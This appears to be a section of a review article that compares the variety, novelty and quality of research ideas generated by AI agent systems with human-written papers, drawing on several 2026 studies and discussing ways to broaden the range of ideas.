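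The five systems were a single prompt, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory, the idea stage of The AI Scientist, and a version of Co-Scientist rebuilt from its published description. Each system ran with five language models, and together the systems produced 219,655 usable ideas. One of the models, Gemma-4-31B-IT, also reduced every idea and every human paper to its research question and method before they were embedded.

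| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between two items in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, estimated from similar papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other rows, they are later papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a research question that the starting papers lacked, while 90.4% included a new method.

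The small size of most of the models doesn't seem to explain the lower breadth. Four of the five had 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth of all (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers). GPT-5.4 accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, and those 2,400 were all based on papers from 2022.

Breadth is the mean distance between pairs of ideas, so duplicates barely change it. If 4,000 ideas consisted of 200 completely different ones with 20 copies of each, only about 0.5% of pairs would be copies, and the breadth would be almost the same as if all 4,000 were different. The 7.5% gap in breadth is therefore weak evidence of how often the systems repeated themselves.

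Tang and Yang also measured the average distance from each idea to the centre of its area, and again found the AI ideas closer together (0.340 against 0.362). This check adds almost no independent evidence. If every embedding has length 1 and m is their average, then in a large set

breadth ≈ 1 − |m|²

average distance to the centre = 1 − |m|

Breadth and distance can each be calculated from the other. The two breadths in the table imply distances of about 0.33 and 0.37, close to the reported values.

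The AI ideas were less varied than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were slightly more varied, though the difference could be due to chance.

The task partly explains the second row of the table. The systems had to base an idea on all five papers, whereas a later human paper needs to cite only one of them, perhaps just for a dataset. Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as the human papers were (0.382 against 0.410), but they had the lowest breadth of the five systems (0.541), meaning they differed least from one another.

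Keyword coverage depends on how many documents the comparison pools. The human papers covered 39.1% of the keywords in the comparisons for three of the models but only 14.2% in the much smaller comparison for GPT-5.4. The citation estimate is an even weaker measure, since its correlation with actual citation scores was only about 0.16 when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers.

### A preference for combining existing work

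Sorting ideas into categories can show what kinds a system favours, which distances between embeddings don't. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers, asked for a new idea, and compared it with the idea in a real paper that had built on the same work. The 11,683 real papers came from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. A language model then classified every idea by the reason for doing the research and by the kind of method, with seven categories for each.

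Depending on the model, connecting separate lines of work was the main reason for 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ideas. Human ideas more often replaced one component of an existing method or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had treated together.

Chen and colleagues used an entropy score, which converts into an effective number of categories, to measure how evenly the ideas were spread. The human ideas used the equivalent of 6.1 equally common reasons out of seven, while the models ranged from 2.9 to 4.4. For methods, the figures were 6.0 for the human ideas and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models.

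The prompt invited the models to connect the supplied papers by asking them to look for gaps across them. However, the models showed the same preference with other prompts, and when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. A more basic problem is that the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each set of AI ideas came from one model. One researcher who wrote 11,683 proposals would probably repeat a few patterns too. The comparison is relevant if many laboratories rely on the same model, but it doesn't show that a model is less versatile than a person.

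*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that 78.4% of generated ideas recombined elements of the papers supplied.

A system's design also affects how varied its ideas are. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) had three people label 24 ideas from each of five systems by type of contribution. Two systems between them proposed a new technique in 45 of 48 ideas. The original version of The AI Scientist did so in 5 of 24, and more often proposed an investigation or a resource such as a dataset. But when it ran on GPT-5.4, it produced the least original ideas of the five systems, so a more even mix of contributions did not make its ideas more original.

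### Reasoning models and missing null hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that some models' hypotheses were as varied as those of human researchers. They used a language model to extract the puzzle the researchers had set out to solve from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the researchers' own.

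Nineteen of these were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses for the same paper clustered together. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their hypotheses were about as spread out as the human ones, with no significant difference.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made ideas less varied. Switching it on raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% in one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in another. Both findings could be correct, because a set of hypotheses can cover many mechanisms and still rely on one type of argument. Chen and colleagues tested only two models, fewer than Bao and colleagues, but switching reasoning on and off isolates its effect better than comparing reasoning models with chat models, which may differ in other ways.

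All 26 models proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, less often than human researchers, who did so in about 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed one, no model did. Null hypotheses are so rare that an average distance would hardly change if they disappeared.

Bao and colleagues also asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate the AI hypotheses. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The ratings show how scientists could narrow a varied set of hypotheses by choosing from it, though they don't measure variety itself. Respondents were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel. How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true affected their willingness more than twice as strongly as its novelty did. Respondents knew that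 the hypotheses came from AI, and what they said they would pursue may differ from what they later do.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* compared AI proposals with the human papers published next in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment changes) and automated research. Six language models each wrote sets of 300 proposals per field, and the human papers appeared between January and August 2026.

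A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each summary, heading by heading, with the summaries most similar to it. Agreement on a heading counted for more if human papers rarely agreed on it.

By this measure, human papers matched one another on 10.5% to 13.9% of their content, depending on the field. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level on average and rarely matched a human paper's approach or plan. Increasing some sets from 300 proposals to the number of human papers improved the result only slightly.

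*IdeaTaste* also measures variety within each set, as the share of a document's content that its closest neighbours don't share. This was 84% to 88% for the human papers. For the AI sets, it depended heavily on the instructions, as two models' results for machine-learning systems show.

| Instructions | K2 Horizon | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The field only | 48.6% | 33.1% |
| A topic for each agent, plus access to other agents' earlier proposals | 84.6% | 82.6% |
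| Human papers, for comparison | 85.0% | 85.0% |

With topics and shared proposals, K2 Horizon almost reached the human level. However, this comparison favours the AI sets, because a document in a set of 300 is less likely to have a close neighbour than one among the 5,188 human papers in this field.

Another test in automated research counted the different combinations of task and method in human and AI sets of equal size. The human papers contained 2,871. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 710 when given only the field, but 3,441 when given assigned topics and shared proposals. By this count, the second AI set was more varied than the human one, but its combinations covered only about half of the human papers' activity. The AI and human sets therefore differed mainly in what they contained.

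### Is matching human work a fair test of originality?

A high match shows that a system can anticipate work in its field, but it doesn't show that the system's ideas are original. As with HindSight, a proposal with no match may be a poor idea or one that nobody else has thought of. Tang and Yang's keyword measure has the same limitation.

Matching human ideas was also a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most but received the lowest expert rating of the six models, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest, 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5. Yet with topics and shared proposals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched only 0.9% of the human content in machine-learning systems, compared with 6.0% for Llama 4 Scout.

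*IdeaTaste* used expert review to test whether AI proposals with no matching human paper were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal.

| Average score (0–100) | AI, matched | AI, unmatched | Human, matched | Human, unmatched |
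|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

*IdeaTaste* offers only thin evidence for its conclusion that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions. They scored only 1.3 points lower than the matched proposals on overall rating and 7.6 points lower on expected success. With 48 proposals in each group, a difference of up to about 10 points could easily arise by chance if scores typically vary by 25 points between proposals. Expected success is also a forecast, and such forecasts predicted results poorly in the Stanford execution study.

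The gap between AI proposals and human papers is larger, but several things could have widened it. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores. The human papers also described ideas that had already been tested in experiments.

Unmatched human papers scored about as well as matched ones, so the lack of a counterpart is not a fault in itself. The review gives no sign that unmatched AI proposals are, on average, better than they look, but a few could still be good. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal a score of 75 and thought a human had written it.

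### A society of 936 agents

Agents that complete whole studies can also be compared with human researchers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks. Thirty-five human-run laboratories chose the topics and supplied the computers, and the agents produced 936 studies with code and data.

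Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour, 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The novelty gap is small and is based on scores from language models that read only the text. In the same project, all 21 text-only judges that the agents tested failed a simple check involving scrambled text.

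Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that AI agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts" than humans. A second comparison, of research on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing its earlier abilities), supports this more directly. In that comparison, 90% of 166 human papers included a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, but only 20% of 125 agent studies did. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution.

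Selection probably exaggerates this gap, because leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had passed no comparable filter. The agents also received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which may have encouraged them to test existing claims instead of proposing methods.

### Ways to widen the range

Assigning topics made the proposals in *IdeaTaste* much more varied. Mixing models may also help a little. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with 0.554 for AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. More variety is useful only if the best ideas remain at least as good, which is easiest to check when a program can score the results.

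Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, made such a check on 12 tasks in biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience. Their method hides part of the task while a model thinks of ideas, because a full description tends to steer it towards familiar approaches. A later stage reads the full description and turns each idea into code. Five models each wrote 112 proposals per task, and a language model grouped the proposals that expressed the same idea. For a proposal in a group of g,

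originality = 1 − log g / log 112

A unique idea scores 1, and an idea shared by ten proposals scores 0.51. The score measures rarity among the generator's own outputs, so a textbook method could score 1 if only one proposal used it. A language model also rated non-obviousness, meaning how hard it would be to predict from existing knowledge that the idea would work.

| Method | Rarity | Non-obviousness | Performance of the top 1% |
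|---|---|---|---|
| Limited description | 0.955 | 0.713 | 0.571 |
| Same prompt, full description | 0.926 | 0.609 | 0.524 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.914 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Cross-domain search | 0.871 | 0.263 | 0.531 |
| No-domain search | 0.598 | 0.104 | 0.530 |

The last three rows of the table are earlier prompting methods. Hiding information increased rarity only slightly compared with using the same prompt with a full description, but it had a larger effect on non-obviousness. The standard errors for performance are about 0.04 to 0.05, so the safest conclusion is that the best proposals were no worse. The table doesn't show whether the average proposal became worse.

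Xu and colleagues then trained a filter to discard weak proposals before the expensive tests. It discarded half of 5,783 new proposals but kept 82% of those in the top 5% for performance. It also kept 79% of those in the top 5% on a score that multiplies rarity, performance and non-obviousness, so it did not simply favour conventional ideas. Language models prompted to do the same kept fewer of the best proposals.

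The filter had learned from 40,733 tested proposals for the same 12 tasks. A laboratory could collect that many results for programs that run automatically, but not for projects that each take a researcher a hundred hours.

Variety also depends on what agents learn about one another's work. In *IdeaTaste*, agents that could read earlier proposals, marked as unvalidated, usually produced sets of proposals at least as varied as those from agents given only a topic. But according to Maier, agents in the 936-agent project that saw one another's scores clustered around an early leader. A designer could therefore show agents the ideas already tried, so that they can avoid repeating them, but withhold the scores until the selection stage.
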